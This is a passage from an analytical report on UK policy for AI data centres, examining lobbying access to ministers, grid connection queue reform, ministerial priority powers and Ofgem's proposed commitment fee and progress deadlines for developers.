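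A temporary plant can also become permanent. A developer who has paid for turbines has a reason to keep running them after the grid connection arrives, especially since British grid electricity is expensive. Some suppliers also want gas to stay in use for longer. *UK Data Centre Power Supplier Accused of Giving ‘Lifeline’ to Fossil Fuel* (Takver, 2026) reports that AVK-SEG, which sells power equipment to data centres, is pressing the government to accept gas-powered AI with carbon capture. Carbon capture equipment is expensive and takes years to pay off, so it is poorly suited to a plant that is supposed to close when the grid connection arrives.

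Ministers say they will allow on-site generation as a form of special help only in rare cases, but a developer applying to the gas network may not need that help. A stricter limit would have to come through planning decisions or environmental permits. But Orwell (2026) reports in *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres* that, under the draft national policy statement for data centres in England, the government would manage the operating emissions of nationally significant projects across the whole economy, against its national climate commitments. This approach has some logic, because a national limit can hold if other sectors cut more. It also makes any one project hard to refuse on climate grounds, since each is small compared with the national total.

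The campaign group Protect the Wild argues that judging sites one at a time hides their combined effect. Pownall's petition to Parliament, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, asks the government to consult on whether to restrict, pause or halt new data centres until it understands their effects on wildlife, water, energy and land. More than 39,000 people signed, but the government refused on 23 November 2026. It said environmental effects should be assessed through planning applications, and pointed to its consultation on the draft policy statement, open until 8 January 2027. The Green Party goes further than the petition. *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’* (Barber, 2026) reports that the party's deputy leader, Rachel Millward, wants to "slam the brakes on new data centres".

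### Who ministers met

Campaigners also object to how the government made the policy. In October 2026 the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption published *Zoned Out*, a study of who had met ministers and senior officials about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. It used the lists of meetings that 11 government departments publish every quarter. The study found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, in each case after choosing the group's area as a zone, and met no environmental organisations.

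The study also counted organisations, and businesses made up 79.3% of that count. According to EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the study and so is not independent of it, ministers met 137 different businesses, which appeared 242 times. The percentage must refer to appearances, because 242 is 79.3% of 305, while 137 is not 79.3% of any whole number. A company that met ministers ten times therefore counts ten times. On the same basis, think tanks and research institutes made about 11 appearances and academics about nine.

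| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ministers' meetings with businesses or trade associations | 84% |
| Businesses' share of all appearances at ministers' meetings | 79.3% |
| Meetings of the most senior civil servants that were with businesses | 95% |
| Ministers' meetings with a trade union | 1 |
| Community groups that met ministers | 2 |
| Environmental organisations that met ministers or the most senior civil servants | 0 |

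The 79.3% is hard to interpret without a comparison. A government that wants companies to spend billions of pounds has to talk to them, and ministers planning ports or railways might well have a similar share. The zero for environmental organisations is meaningful even without a comparison, because over two years ministers had more than 300 chances to hear from one about a programme with obvious effects on water, land and emissions, and on this record they never did. In the three months before the November 2025 package, all 30 of the outside participants whom ministers met on AI infrastructure were businesses.

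The lists are incomplete. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) points out that ministers need not report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu calls, and that their special advisers need not report meetings with lobbyists. One adviser to Keir Starmer reportedly held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. These gaps probably hide more contact with businesses than with environmental groups, but an environmental group with no listed meetings could still have written to a department or met a junior official.

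*The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said it had engaged with environmental organisations through correspondence and conferences, on condition that the claim not be attributed to it. DSIT refused two freedom of information requests for the organisations' names because the search would take too long. Smoke then asked 20 large environmental organisations. Nine replied, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the bird charity RSPB, and all nine said they had not been consulted. The other 11 did not reply, so DSIT's claim could still be true, but it has offered no evidence for it.

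According to EuropeanPowell, half of the ten local authorities and devolved governments affected by the zones had no contact with DSIT's ministers or most senior officials before the decision, apart from their formal applications. The AI Energy Council, which the government set up in April 2025 to work out how clean energy could power AI, included Microsoft, Google and Amazon but no environmental group. Its working group on sustainability had met once by July 2026.

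A count of meetings can show who had access, but not what anyone said or whether it changed a decision. Scotland's lobbying records give some indication of what was said. Transparency International UK looked at 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament since 2022, and found that lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it in 63% of them and discussed its risks in 9%. This doesn't show that lobbyists wrote the policy, but it makes it more likely that ministers heard about the benefits in detail and heard about the costs mostly from people with a reason to play them down.

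The government has since consulted on the rules for grid priority and planning, but it had already decided to have zones. Spotlight on Corruption wants no new zones or AI data centres until strict criteria are in place and environmental and social assessments have been published for each zone. It would apparently accept the programme on those terms.

### Whether ministers should choose at all

A market-minded economist could object to the zones even if ministers had consulted every environmental group. On this view, ministers cannot know which projects will make the best use of scarce capacity, and letting them choose gives every developer a reason to lobby. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to use resources well is scattered among many people, and that prices combine it better than a planner can. In 1959 Ronald Coase applied similar reasoning to radio frequencies,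 which American regulators gave away after comparing applicants' merits. He thought they should go to whoever would pay most, and many governments now auction them. Like a frequency, a British grid connection is scarce, valuable and cheap to request.

The zones give this view some support. Ministers comparing projects have to rely on information from the developers, who gain by exaggerating. In replies to freedom of information requests cited by EuropeanPowell, DSIT acknowledged that the job estimate for the North East zone came from the developer. DSIT used the same figure for South Wales and scaled it down for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales. The £20 billion of investment announced for the North East was an estimate of what it would take to use the site's electricity supply, and no one had committed that money.

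AI companies also hired 38 former ministers and senior officials between July 2024 and September 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption. One was Imran Shafi, DSIT's former director of AI opportunities, who joined the data centre company Nscale in June 2025. These moves are not evidence of biased decisions, but such people are more valuable to companies when officials choose which projects get special treatment than when a queue or an auction decides.

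Ministers can answer that an auction would reward the right projects only if prices reflected costs and benefits accurately, and in Britain they often don't. Great Britain has a single wholesale electricity price, which the government decided in July 2025 to keep, so a bidder would have little reason to choose a location where its demand helps the grid. Economists who favour markets would reply that the government should correct the price instead of choosing projects, and that it can buy computing for the health service if it wants to provide it.

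Another worry is that technology companies would outbid everyone else for electricity capacity, but ordinary house builders could probably afford to compete, because capacity is a small part of what a home is worth. If each home needs 5 to 10 kilowatts, one megawatt supplies 100 to 200 homes, which would sell for £25 million to £50 million at an assumed £250,000 each. Ofgem puts the average cost of a data centre at £9.5 million per megawatt. The comparison is rough, because it sets sale prices against building costs, and what a developer can bid depends on its profit. Affordable housing and hospitals have less money to bid with and would need protection.

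West London is a partial counterexample to the claim that officials choose badly. The GLA gave priority to stalled homes with affordable housing grants and helped a hospital expansion get power. But it was finding small amounts of spare capacity for projects it knew well, which is much easier than ranking rival 500 MW data centres by their value to the country. An economist of Coase's school could accept growth zones as a guide to where the grid has room, if developers paid for the capacity and ministers did not decide who got it.

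## Does priority in the grid queue bring power sooner?

Ministers plan to decide who gets scarce grid capacity, and they argue that the data centres they choose could have power years earlier. That is plausible for the chosen data centres, but moving a project up the queue does not build any lines, and in the government's own examples the time gained comes largely at the expense of other projects. By early December 2026 the government had published nothing to show that it had moved any project.

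### How the reformed queue orders projects

Under the old rules, a project's place depended on when its developer applied, so a stalled project held up the ones behind it. The UK government calls the new principle "first ready and needed, first connected". For a large project on the transmission grid, it works like this:

1. The developer waits for an application window. NESO will probably open two a year.
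2. NESO checks that the project is ready, which mainly means that the developer has secured rights to the land.
3. If the project is a power station or a battery, NESO also checks whether the national plan has room for it.
4. A project that fails a check goes to Gate 1, and one that passes goes to Gate 2.
5. NESO puts the Gate 2 projects that want capacity in the same area into a batch and ranks them. The first few share the capacity that the grid can offer soon. The others get later dates, after the network company has built new lines.

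Gate 1 is worth little to a developer. It keeps a project in the process but brings no capacity, place in the queue or guarantee of a connection, according to NESO's *Gate 1 information*. The transmission company also stops any works it no longer needs to do. According to NESO's *About Connections Reform*, developers whose projects fail the checks can either end their agreements or accept Gate 1 and try for Gate 2 in a later window.

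In an example the government gives, a project's rank within its batch depends on when the developer obtained land rights. The system therefore still rewards developers who move early, but they now need to secure land early rather than apply early.

The third step has the most effect on power stations. The government's Clean Power 2030 Action Plan sets out how much of each technology, such as solar or offshore wind, the country needs in each of 11 transmission zones and 8 distribution zones in 2030 and 2035. If a zone already has enough solar farms, the next solar farm proposed there goes to Gate 1 even if it is ready to build. When NESO applied the new tests to the old queue, more than 300 GW of generation and storage lost its place.

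The plan sets capacities for generation and storage but not for users of electricity. The rules therefore class every demand project as outside the plan's scope, and all of them pass the third step automatically. Only the readiness test could still remove them, and it removed few. NESO (2025) reported almost 100 GW of transmission demand in the new pipeline, about as much as the queue had held in June. In February, National Grid (2026) counted about 70 GW of this on its own network in England and Wales.

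The government is also considering a data centre strategy that would set targets for each region. NESO would test applications against those targets from the second application window after the queue reopens, with some protection for projects already well advanced. Energy UK (2026), the trade association for the energy industry, neither supported nor opposed the idea because the proposal lacked detail. It was concerned that if developers secure connection dates before the strategy exists, they could fix the location and design of many large sites without regard to what the energy system needs.

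### The powers in the 2025 Act

NESO can already give some projects priority by "designating" them. It may designate a project that is critical to security of supply or to running the system, greatly reduces grid constraints, uses a very new technology, or takes unusually long to build. NESO has to consult the public for at least 28 days and publish its reasons. Ofgem then has 28 days to reject the designation.

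The government wants to add a sixth category, for demand projects that ministers consider nationally important. It would rely on three sections of the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025.

| Section | What it allows | How long the power lasts | How the government plans to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Ministers or Ofgem can rewrite licences, industry codes and the methods NESO follows | Limited period | To make NESO treat the government's chosen projects as designated, and reserve capacity for them |
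| 17 | Ministers or Ofgem can order NESO and network companies to change customers' connection agreements | Limited period | If necessary, to apply tougher entry rules to data centres already in the queue |
| 18 | Ministers can designate a document that NESO and network companies must "have regard to" | Permanent | To publish a list of strategic projects, including growth zones |

Ministers and Ofgem may use sections 14 and 17 only to improve the way connections are managed, but under the Act, changes to the order of the queue count as an improvement. The government says it needs these powers because a substantial reform can take years through the normal process, in which companies lead changes to industry codes.

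To give a data centre priority, ministers would first use section 14 to change NESO's rules. They would then use a statutory instrument, a type of law that ministers can make without a new Act, to designate a strategic plan that names the project. NESO's duty to have regard to the plan would require it to consider the plan seriously but not to follow it, so the energy secretary would also send NESO a direction, a formal order to treat the project as designated. The direction would have to identify the project, explain why the plan covers it and arrive before the application window closes.

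The UK government's draft rules would exempt these directions from the 28-day public consultation and from Ofgem's right to reject them. Ministers could therefore favour a project with fewer checks than NESO faces when it does the same thing. This has some justification, since ministers, unlike NESO, answer to Parliament, and another two months of process would delay projects that are supposed to be urgent. But the checks give other developers a chance to point out how a decision would harm them, and the drafts include no substitute.

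Under the drafts, a minister who reserves capacity must confirm having considered the legal duty to protect electricity consumers. An ordinary designation requires no such statement, although it could also raise other customers' costs. The minister's general legal duties may apply even without this statement.

All of this concerns the transmission grid. The government wants similar priority for strategic projects on the local distribution grids, but it left the necessary rule changes out of the March 2026 consultation.

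### How far the government had got by December 2026

The consultation closed on 15 April 2026, and the government said it would summarise the responses within 12 weeks, by 8 July. At the end of May, it was still "analysing your feedback". In late July, after the change of prime minister, Ofgem said only that the government had consulted on the priority scheme. Ministers repeated the promise of priority in the Data Centre Covenant in October, but Bot Mutiny found no definition of a strategic data centre in it.

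By early December, the government had apparently not responded to the consultation, designated a plan that names any of the five growth zones, or issued a direction to NESO. If so, no zone yet had legal priority in the queue. The parliamentary briefing by Clark and colleagues describes the government as having tried to improve matters by "prioritising strategically significant projects", including data centres in the zones. That is a fair account of the policy, but it could give the impression that the legal steps to carry it out had already been taken.

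Even with the legal steps complete, ministers would have to wait for NESO's next application window. The transmission queue closed to new applications at the end of June 2025. NESO consulted in March and April 2026 on updated methods for the next window, then sent them to Ofgem, which makes the final decision on them. Every kind of priority on offer depends on a window. NESO ranks batches during a window, ministers have to request a reservation before one closes, and a project offered another project's capacity has to apply for it in the next one.

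### The Connections Accelerator Service

The Connections Accelerator Service began a pilot phase in December 2025, supporting data centres, manufacturers, prisons and hospitals. It grew out of an informal service that the government says had "secured or safeguarded" over £35 billion of investment. Some of that investment would presumably have gone ahead without the service, but the government does not say how much.

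The UK government chooses projects for the service in three stages. First, a government department or mayoral authority sponsors the project and is responsible for checking that it is credible and that the data is accurate.

In the second stage, officials score the project from 1 to 4 on each criterion and add up the scores. The economic criteria are capital investment, long-term jobs and how well the sector fits the government's Industrial Strategy. Officials score a project with mainly social benefits, such as a hospital, on how much it contributes to the government's other missions. They can also add a "boost" for national security or exceptional public interest.

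Projects that reach the minimum score go on to regional lists, where officials and the network companies consider which ones the local grid could connect. Only a few can enter the service, because the network companies lack the staff to help more.

Under this scoring, data centres should do better on investment than on jobs. At Ofgem's average cost, a 500 MW site represents £4.75 billion of investment, which should earn a high mark. But Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. If a data centre scored 4 for investment, 1 for jobs and 4 for its sector, it would have 9 points out of 12. A factory with a tenth of the investment and five times the jobs might also score 9, with 2, 4 and 3 points respectively. The jobs figures need checking too, because they may come from the developer,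 as they did for the North East zone.

A more serious weakness is that neither set of criteria covers a project's effect on the electricity system. Energy UK warned that leaving this out could raise both emissions and costs for other customers. A data centre near Slough and an identical one in Lanarkshire would get the same score, although only the second would use wind power that the grid now wastes. The third stage covers the local grid, but only whether a connection is feasible. Energy UK wants priority to go to projects that use surplus renewable power, or whose waste heat can warm nearby buildings. That would fit the government's case for growth zones better than the present scoring.

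Selection for the service does not guarantee an earlier date. Mostly it helps a developer to find a flexible connection, which can take several forms:

- With a non-firm connection, the user has to cut its draw when the grid is congested.
- A ramped connection starts small and grows over several years.
- A profiled connection follows an agreed pattern, such as lower use on winter evenings.

Flexible connections can bring power sooner without making anyone else wait, because they use capacity that is unused for much of the year. A line with no room at 6 pm in January may have plenty on most other days. Energy UK says data centre operators often dislike the idea because they do not want to interrupt their computing. It argues that batteries and other local power sources could cover the congested hours, allowing a data centre to open several years before its full grid connection is ready. It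 also wants limits on the number and duration of flexible connections in each area, so that network companies do not rely on them and delay building new lines.

The government has asked whether very large users such as data centres should have to accept some flexibility as a condition of connecting. Energy UK welcomed a minimum level of flexibility for data centres and thinks users who volunteer for more should move through the queue faster.

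### Who moves up and who gives way

The stronger forms of priority are reallocation, reservation and ranking within a batch. In its March 2026 consultation, the UK government illustrated them with four invented projects.

| Project | With priority | Without priority | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre, 200 MW (reallocation) | All 200 MW in 2029 | 100 MW in 2031 and 100 MW in 2033 | A 100 MW data centre that could have moved from 2031 to 2029 |
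| Port, 50 MW (reallocation) | 2036 | 2040 | The next suitable project in line |
| Future growth zone, 500 MW (reservation) | 2034 | No date given | Ready projects that want the same capacity |
| Green steel project, 100 MW (ranking) | 2033 | 2038 | The project that would have been third in the batch |

The AI data centre in the first example has a connection date of 2033. Two data centres are ahead of it at the same substation, one of 200 MW due in 2029 and one of 100 MW due in 2031. The 200 MW project drops out. Under the present rules, NESO would offer the freed capacity to the 100 MW project, and the AI data centre would get half its power in 2031 and the rest in 2033. With priority, the AI data centre would take all 200 MW in 2029. The smaller data centre would keep its contracted date of 2031 but lose the chance to connect two years sooner.

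Priority seems to make much better use of the grid here. Each megawatt connected a year early counts as one megawatt-year. Under the present rules, each of the two data centres gets 100 MW two years early, a total of 400 megawatt-years. With priority, the AI data centre gets 200 MW four years early, which is 800 megawatt-years.

But the present rules do badly in this example only because half of the freed capacity goes unused in 2029. The departing project released 200 MW, and the smaller data centre needs only 100 MW. The government does not explain why the AI data centre could not have the rest. One possible reason is that a substation has a limited number of bays, the slots where circuits connect, and it may not be possible to split a bay between two customers. If the AI data centre could take the spare 100 MW in 2029 and another 100 MW in 2031, the present rules would also produce 800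 megawatt-years, with 600 for the AI data centre and 200 for the smaller one. Priority would then only move 200 megawatt-years from one data centre to another, without increasing the total. If each bay does have to go to a single customer, NESO could match bays to projects of the right size without ministers deciding which projects get priority.

The port is the best example for the government's side. It has an offer for 2040 but wants to replace its equipment with electric machinery in 2036. In 2028 a 60 MW data centre due to connect in 2036 leaves the queue, and NESO offers the port 50 MW of that capacity. If the port missed 2036, it would buy new fossil-fuelled equipment and keep it until 2046, so a four-year delay in connecting would delay its emissions cuts by ten years. A delay can harm one project far more than another, but a project's place in the queue doesn't reflect that. Data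 centres would not be the only strategic users, so a port or a steelworks could get capacity that a growth zone wanted.

An auction could reveal some of these differences, because users with more to lose from waiting would bid more. The government asked whether auctions should be used to reallocate or reserve capacity. Energy UK replied that data centre developers would win every auction, and suggested separate auctions for different kinds of user. Ordinary house builders could probably compete, but a port with 50 MW of cranes to electrify would struggle to outbid an AI company.

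In the reservation example, the grid could supply 500 MW to an area in 2034. The government knows of an established developer who wants to build a large data centre there but has neither land rights nor a grid application. Ministers signal in a designated plan that they intend to create a zone, and NESO reserves the capacity for "Project V", a placeholder that counts as having passed Gate 2. The transmission company starts work. In 2028 the developer buys the land, applies in the next window, and takes over the agreement and its liabilities from NESO.

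This would let construction start years before the developer is ready, which could save significant time, although the government does not estimate how much. But it departs from the principle of connecting ready projects first. A company with land and finance for a factory could apply in 2027 and be placed behind a data centre project that has neither. If the data centre developer never buys the land, NESO will be liable for the cost of the works. NESO recovers its costs through charges on electricity, so customers would probably pay for any works that nobody else could use.

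In the steel example, seven projects compete for capacity. The grid can connect the first three before it needs major reinforcement, which will not be complete until 2038. If the queue were ordered by the date of land rights, the steel project would come fifth and connect in 2038. With priority, it comes first and connects in 2033. The government does not say what happens to the other projects. The project that would have been third drops to fourth, and if the projects need similar amounts of capacity, its connection is delayed by five years, from 2033 to 2038.

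None of these projects takes away a connection date that another developer has already signed for, which is an important protection for investors. But their priority still disadvantages other developers, some of whom miss out on an earlier date or receive a worse first offer.

### The promise of up to five years

On these figures, only the steel project would get the maximum promised saving of five years. The AI data centre would connect four years before its existing date, but half of its power would have come two years early anyway. The UK government calls the dates illustrative and warns that priority "cannot guarantee earlier connection dates".

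Reallocation works only if a project similar to the strategic project, and reasonably close to it, leaves the queue. The substation must also have a suitable layout, and the transmission company must be able to bring its own works forward. This is harder for a growth zone because of its size. Only 40 of the roughly 315 data centres in the queue have contracts for 500 MW or more, so a single departure will seldom free enough capacity, and several smaller departures would help only if they were in the same part of the grid.

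Reallocation is also the only one of the three mechanisms that the government expects to do much for growth zones before 2030. In its examples of the other two, the reserved capacity arrives in 2034 and the favoured batch connects in 2033. Ofgem counts 8.2 GW of data centres due to connect by 2030. That is the most that other data centres could give up by then, and many developers will want to keep their dates. How many leave the queue will depend largely on the fee and deadlines that Ofgem has proposed for data centres in it.

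The government has not put a value on any of this, but it promised a separate analysis with figures. It expects the measures for reserving and reallocating capacity to have "modest effects" at first, and the net effect of its proposals to be small enough to qualify for the lighter rules that apply to minor regulation. DSIT estimates that the whole growth zone package could bring up to £100 billion of extra investment. That could still be right if most of the benefit comes later, or from cheaper electricity and planning reform, but the government has not shown this.

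The government also says there is too much uncertainty to tell whether connecting these projects sooner would raise or lower other customers' bills. It accepts that delays to projects without priority may bring costs, but has not estimated those either.

Energy UK agreed that the government had a reason to intervene in the queue, but disagreed with its account of the impacts. It considered the earlier assessment behind the analysis out of date, and noted that the government's table of affected groups left out the local network operators, which connect most electricity users. It also asked how many projects the government expected to leave the queue, and whether reserving capacity for data centres would delay power stations. Energy UK's members include companies that build power stations, so it has an interest in the last question. The question is still reasonable, because power stations and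 data centres need many of the same substations and engineers.

A better test would compare each growth zone's connection date before and after it received priority. The government's consultation contains no such comparison, and none is possible yet because no zone has legal priority. Peter Griffiths, the founder of Argyll Data Development, welcomed the covenant's offer of grid access but told City AM that what mattered was "how quickly it turns proposed capacity into working infrastructure".

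### Dates that have already slipped

Even a firm date in the reformed queue is not very secure. During the reform, NESO gave some of the most advanced projects "protected" status so they could keep their existing dates. According to Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, a newsletter for building contractors, Ofgem reported in February 2026 that 210 of 340 protected projects (62%) would have their date or their connection point changed.

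The figure of 340 projects does not show how long the delays are. A project that moves to another substation may still connect on time, and the 340 were probably mostly power stations and batteries. If every project's date slips by a year, a strategic project keeps its lead over the others. But the date matters more to a developer than the lead, because the developer has to tell customers when the computers will be running. A place at the front of a batch is a weaker promise than protected status was, and NESO could not keep all of its promises to protected projects.

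The reform has also run late. As of December 2025, the last Gate 2 offers were due in September 2026. NESO said in January that it would miss its dates, and it issued the first offer in February, to a protected project in Scotland, as Energymagz reported. Under a revised timetable set out by the consultancy Natural Power, offers for connections after 2030 are due to continue until mid-March 2027, about six months later than planned. National Grid's *Gate 2 Phase 1 offer schedule* gave some customers on its local networks expected offer dates of 20 or 27 November 2026 and acceptance deadlines of 28 December or 4 January.

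More than 700 projects had received grid connection offers by 10 June, according to Offshore Engineer's *Britain Offers Grid Connections to More Than 700 Projects* (2026). But Ofgem's assessment of NESO's performance that year found that the connections reform had failed on multiple counts, according to *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026).

Much of this delay comes from studying projects and preparing offers, which has to be done for strategic projects too. NESO would have to match them with freed capacity, set up reservations and rank them in new batches, while the transmission companies redesign the connections. These organisations are still working through the backlog from the last reform. Ministers can order NESO to put a data centre first, but engineers still have to plan its connection, and there are already too few of them for the Connections Accelerator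 Service to take more than a handful of projects.

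## Can fees, deadlines and self-built connections shorten the wait?

A growth zone can get reallocated capacity only when another project gives it up, and developers in the queue have had little reason to leave. To change that, Ofgem proposed in July 2026 a large deposit that developers would lose if they dropped out, and deadlines for proving that a project is real. Ofgem also wants to use Britain's existing lines and engineers to connect more data centres, by letting developers build their own connections or accept less power at busy times. Most of these measures were still proposals in early December.

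### Where the capacity is

The data centres in the queue have asked for anything from 1 MW to 1,500 MW each.

| Size of request | Projects | Total capacity | Share of capacity | Average request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW | 0.1% | 7 MW |
| 10–50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW | 1.9% | 29 MW |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW | 4.8% | 68 MW |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW | 50.2% | 221 MW |
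| 500 MW or more | 40 | 31,408 MW | 43.0% | 785 MW |

If all 109 projects of up to 100 MW left the queue, they would free less than 5 GW. Ten average projects from the largest size band would free nearly 8 GW, more than the government's target for 2030. Any measure meant to make room for growth zones therefore has to work on big projects, whose developers are often the best funded.

### The commitment fee

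The Data Centre Commitment Fee is really a returnable deposit. Developers would have to guarantee the full amount when they accept a grid offer, and keep the guarantee in place until the connection goes live. Ofgem would accept cash, a bank's letter of credit, or a performance bond from a bank or an approved company, so a developer with good credit might never hand over any money. The sum is simple:

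fee = capacity in MW × £9.5 million × a percentage between 2.5% and 7.5%

That comes to between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW, several times the foreign rates that Ofgem looked at. A 500 MW project, the smallest that would normally fill a growth zone, would need a guarantee of about £119 million to £356 million. If every data centre covered by the fee stayed in the queue, the guarantees would total roughly £17 billion to £51 billion.

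The £9.5 million is the average building cost per megawatt, taken from developers' own estimates with the outliers removed. Large data centres cost less per megawatt. For those of 500 MW or more on the transmission grid, developers reported an average of about £7.5 million, so the fee would be 3.2% to 9.6% of what they expect to spend. For projects of 50 to 100 MW, they reported £12.6 million, so it would be 1.9% to 5.7%. Ofgem noticed the difference but kept a single rate because it had figures for only 19 of the largest projects, and because setting rates by size would tempt developers to split their projects.

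A developer would lose the fee if it dropped out, failed to meet the rules on progress, or turned the project into something other than a data centre. If it cut its requested capacity, it would lose the fee on the part it gave up. Going from 500 MW to 400 MW, for example, would mean losing £24 million to £71 million. Ofgem would use forfeited money to lower the transmission charges that electricity customers pay.

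The fee would apply to data centres of 40 MW or more, which account for 99% of the data centre capacity in the queue. It would cover existing and new projects on the transmission grid, and those on local grids if they affect transmission. Ofgem found only five projects above the threshold that would not pay because they don't affect transmission. Data centres due to connect within six months of the fee's introduction would also be exempt.

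Developers could leave without paying until the fee takes effect. Those who have signed a connection offer would then have three months to provide the guarantee, and those with an unsigned offer would have two. Many would probably wait for the final decision before leaving, since staying until then costs them nothing extra. Ofgem stopped taking responses to *Proposed data centre connection reforms* on 16 September and planned to decide later in 2026. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) still described the fee as proposed on 20 November, and Ofgem had apparently not announced a decision by early December.

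The fee would come on top of the security that developers already give for the cost of their connection works. In Ofgem's sample of 19 data centre projects, this security averaged 11.2% of the building cost under the present rules. A proposed change to the industry code, CMP417, would reduce it to about 0.2% when a developer accepts an offer. Even the highest fee and the reduced security combined would then be less than the present average. If the change is not made, the fee and security together would average 13.7% to 18.7% of the building cost. Ofgem assumed in its assessment that the change would go ahead, but in July it had not yet decided on it.

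These figures are hard to reconcile with Ofgem's view that holding a place in the queue is cheap. One explanation may be that many developers have not yet accepted the offers that trigger the full security.

Ofgem tested the fee on an imaginary 100 MW data centre that would earn 14.7% a year without it. With a connection in 2029, the return fell to 14.5% at the lowest fee and 14.2% at the highest. With a connection in 2035, it fell to 14.0% and 13.0%. Ofgem concluded that viable projects would not suffer much. But in the 2035 case the highest fee cut the project's value in today's money by a third, from £127 million to £84 million. This is the worst case, because it assumes the developer deposits cash and gets no interest on it.

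The fee would therefore put the most pressure on projects with late connection dates, although the network causes much of their wait. It would cost least for the 8.2 GW of data centres due to connect by 2030, the capacity most wanted for the growth zones. A developer who expects to fail would still have a reason to leave the queue early, but one who is unsure could stay for a few years at modest cost.

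The fee also makes the grid more expensive to use, but it does not apply to gas. One respondent to an earlier Ofgem exercise wanted the same charge on gas connections, so that data centres would not switch to gas to avoid it. Ofgem has not proposed a gas charge, but it is gathering data on gas connections.

### Deadlines for showing progress

Ofgem's second proposal would add tests for data centres of 10 MW or more, on top of the deadlines that all projects in the queue already face. A project that misses one could lose its place and its fee.

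| Stage | Existing requirement | Proposed addition for data centres | Deadline if connecting in 2–3 years | Deadline if connecting in 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0.5 | None | Non-binding evidence of a customer or user | 6 months after signing | 6 months after signing |
| M1 | Start the planning process | None | 18 months before connection | 48 months before connection |
| M2 | Obtain planning permission | Order major electrical equipment | 12 months before connection | 30 months before connection |
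| M6 | Agree a construction plan | Prove finance and technical design; some developers also need a binding customer contract | 9 months before connection | 18 months before connection |

A developer could prove its finances with an investment-grade credit rating, meaning at least BBB- from Standard & Poor's or Fitch, or Baa3 from Moody's. A parent company's rating would count only if the parent had legally committed itself to the project. Developers without a rating could offer a letter of credit, a cash deposit or similar support, but Ofgem has not said how much would be enough. For the technical test, an independent body would have to certify the design against one of three recognised standards.

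Under the customer test, a developer that plans to lease or sell the data centre would need a binding contract by M6. Ofgem prefers that the contract cover at least 20% of the computing capacity for at least a year, though it is also consulting on 50% and on no minimum. A developer that plans to run the data centre itself would not need a binding contract. Projects could switch routes once, and would then have six months to provide any missing evidence.

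Ofgem decided against a new test that would use planning permission to judge readiness, although many developers wanted one and 53 of the 120 respondents to its February call for input supported the idea. It rejected the test because councils ask for different things before granting outline permission, which can also expire before a distant connection date. Full permission needs a detailed design, which developers often cannot settle until they know what connection they will get.

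The first of the new tests is easy to pass, because a memorandum of understanding commits the customer to nothing. The harder tests come late. Ofgem's financial model allows two years to build a data centre, but M6 falls only nine to 18 months before connection. If a project fails then, another developer can use the capacity on time only if it is already well into construction. The equipment test also comes late. Industry told Ofgem that transformers can take two to three years to arrive, so a serious developer connecting in two or three years would have to order them long before the deadline. The milestones should stop failed projects from blocking the queue for ever, but most early removals would have to come from the fee.

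### Speculative, or only short of money?

Most developers support a fee in principle. According to Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026), 76 of the 120 respondents (63%) favoured some financial mechanism, 14 opposed it and 30 gave no view. The supporters included 28 of the 40 respondents whom Ofgem identified as data centre developers. But developers gain when rivals leave the queue, and some respondents complained that they could not judge the options without knowing the likely size of the fee. The 63% therefore does not show support for a fee of £237,500 per MW or more.

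A single lump-sum deposit had the support of 18 respondents, compared with 31 for a deposit that developers get back in stages as they make progress and 36 for one that grows over time. The growing deposit resembles the fee that Ofgem (2025) had approved for power stations. Ofgem scored the three designs out of five on each of four criteria. All three got the same total, 11 out of 15, for deterring weak projects, encouraging them to leave and speeding up the rest. The lump sum came first only because it scored highest on simplicity, a criterion that Ofgem added after the call for input. Simplicity matters when NESO is already behind with its work, but the scores are not evidence that a lump sum is better at removing speculators.

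At present, a landowner with a poor site risks little by waiting. In principle, a deposit should most discourage the projects least likely to succeed. If a landowner with a 100 MW site had to guarantee £23.75 million, the lowest fee, they would lose it unless a buyer took over the project. With a 20% chance of finding a buyer, the landowner would need a profit of £95 million on the sale to break even on average, compared with about £6 million if the chance were 80%.

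This works only for developers who can raise the guarantee. A bank will usually give a large technology company a letter of credit for a small yearly charge, but it may ask a small firm to deposit the whole sum in cash. Ofgem argues that a developer who cannot find the money has probably failed to convince customers, lenders and investors, whom it considers the best judges of a project. That is often true, but respondents said that investors want certainty about the connection before they commit, and a good site owned by a small firm could fail for that reason.

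Rich companies can also afford to hold more sites than they need. A technology company that wanted one 500 MW site could hold three and abandon two, losing about £240 million in deposits under the lowest fee. The site it kept would cost about £4.75 billion to build, so the company might see the lost deposits as reasonable insurance. Ofgem expects the fee to make developers hold fewer spare sites, and it probably would, but smaller firms would have to cut back first.

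Even developers who intend to build could lose the fee. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that it could fall due before a developer has secured full land and planning rights. If the council then refuses permission, the developer of a 500 MW site could lose at least £119 million. The exemptions Ofgem proposes do not cover this. The risk would matter less to a growth zone where planning was already settled, so the fee may give the zones an advantage without ministers having to legislate for it.

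Frontier Economics' *Datacentre connections* (2026) accepts that speculative projects are a real problem but warns that the fee "risks creating a different problem". Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) expects an "outright cull". Even the lowest fee in Ofgem's range would make developers risk tens of millions of pounds on an option that is now nearly free, so it looks like the better starting point. A higher fee would remove more speculators, but also more small firms with good sites. Ofgem could raise the fee later, and developers would then get three months to leave without paying.

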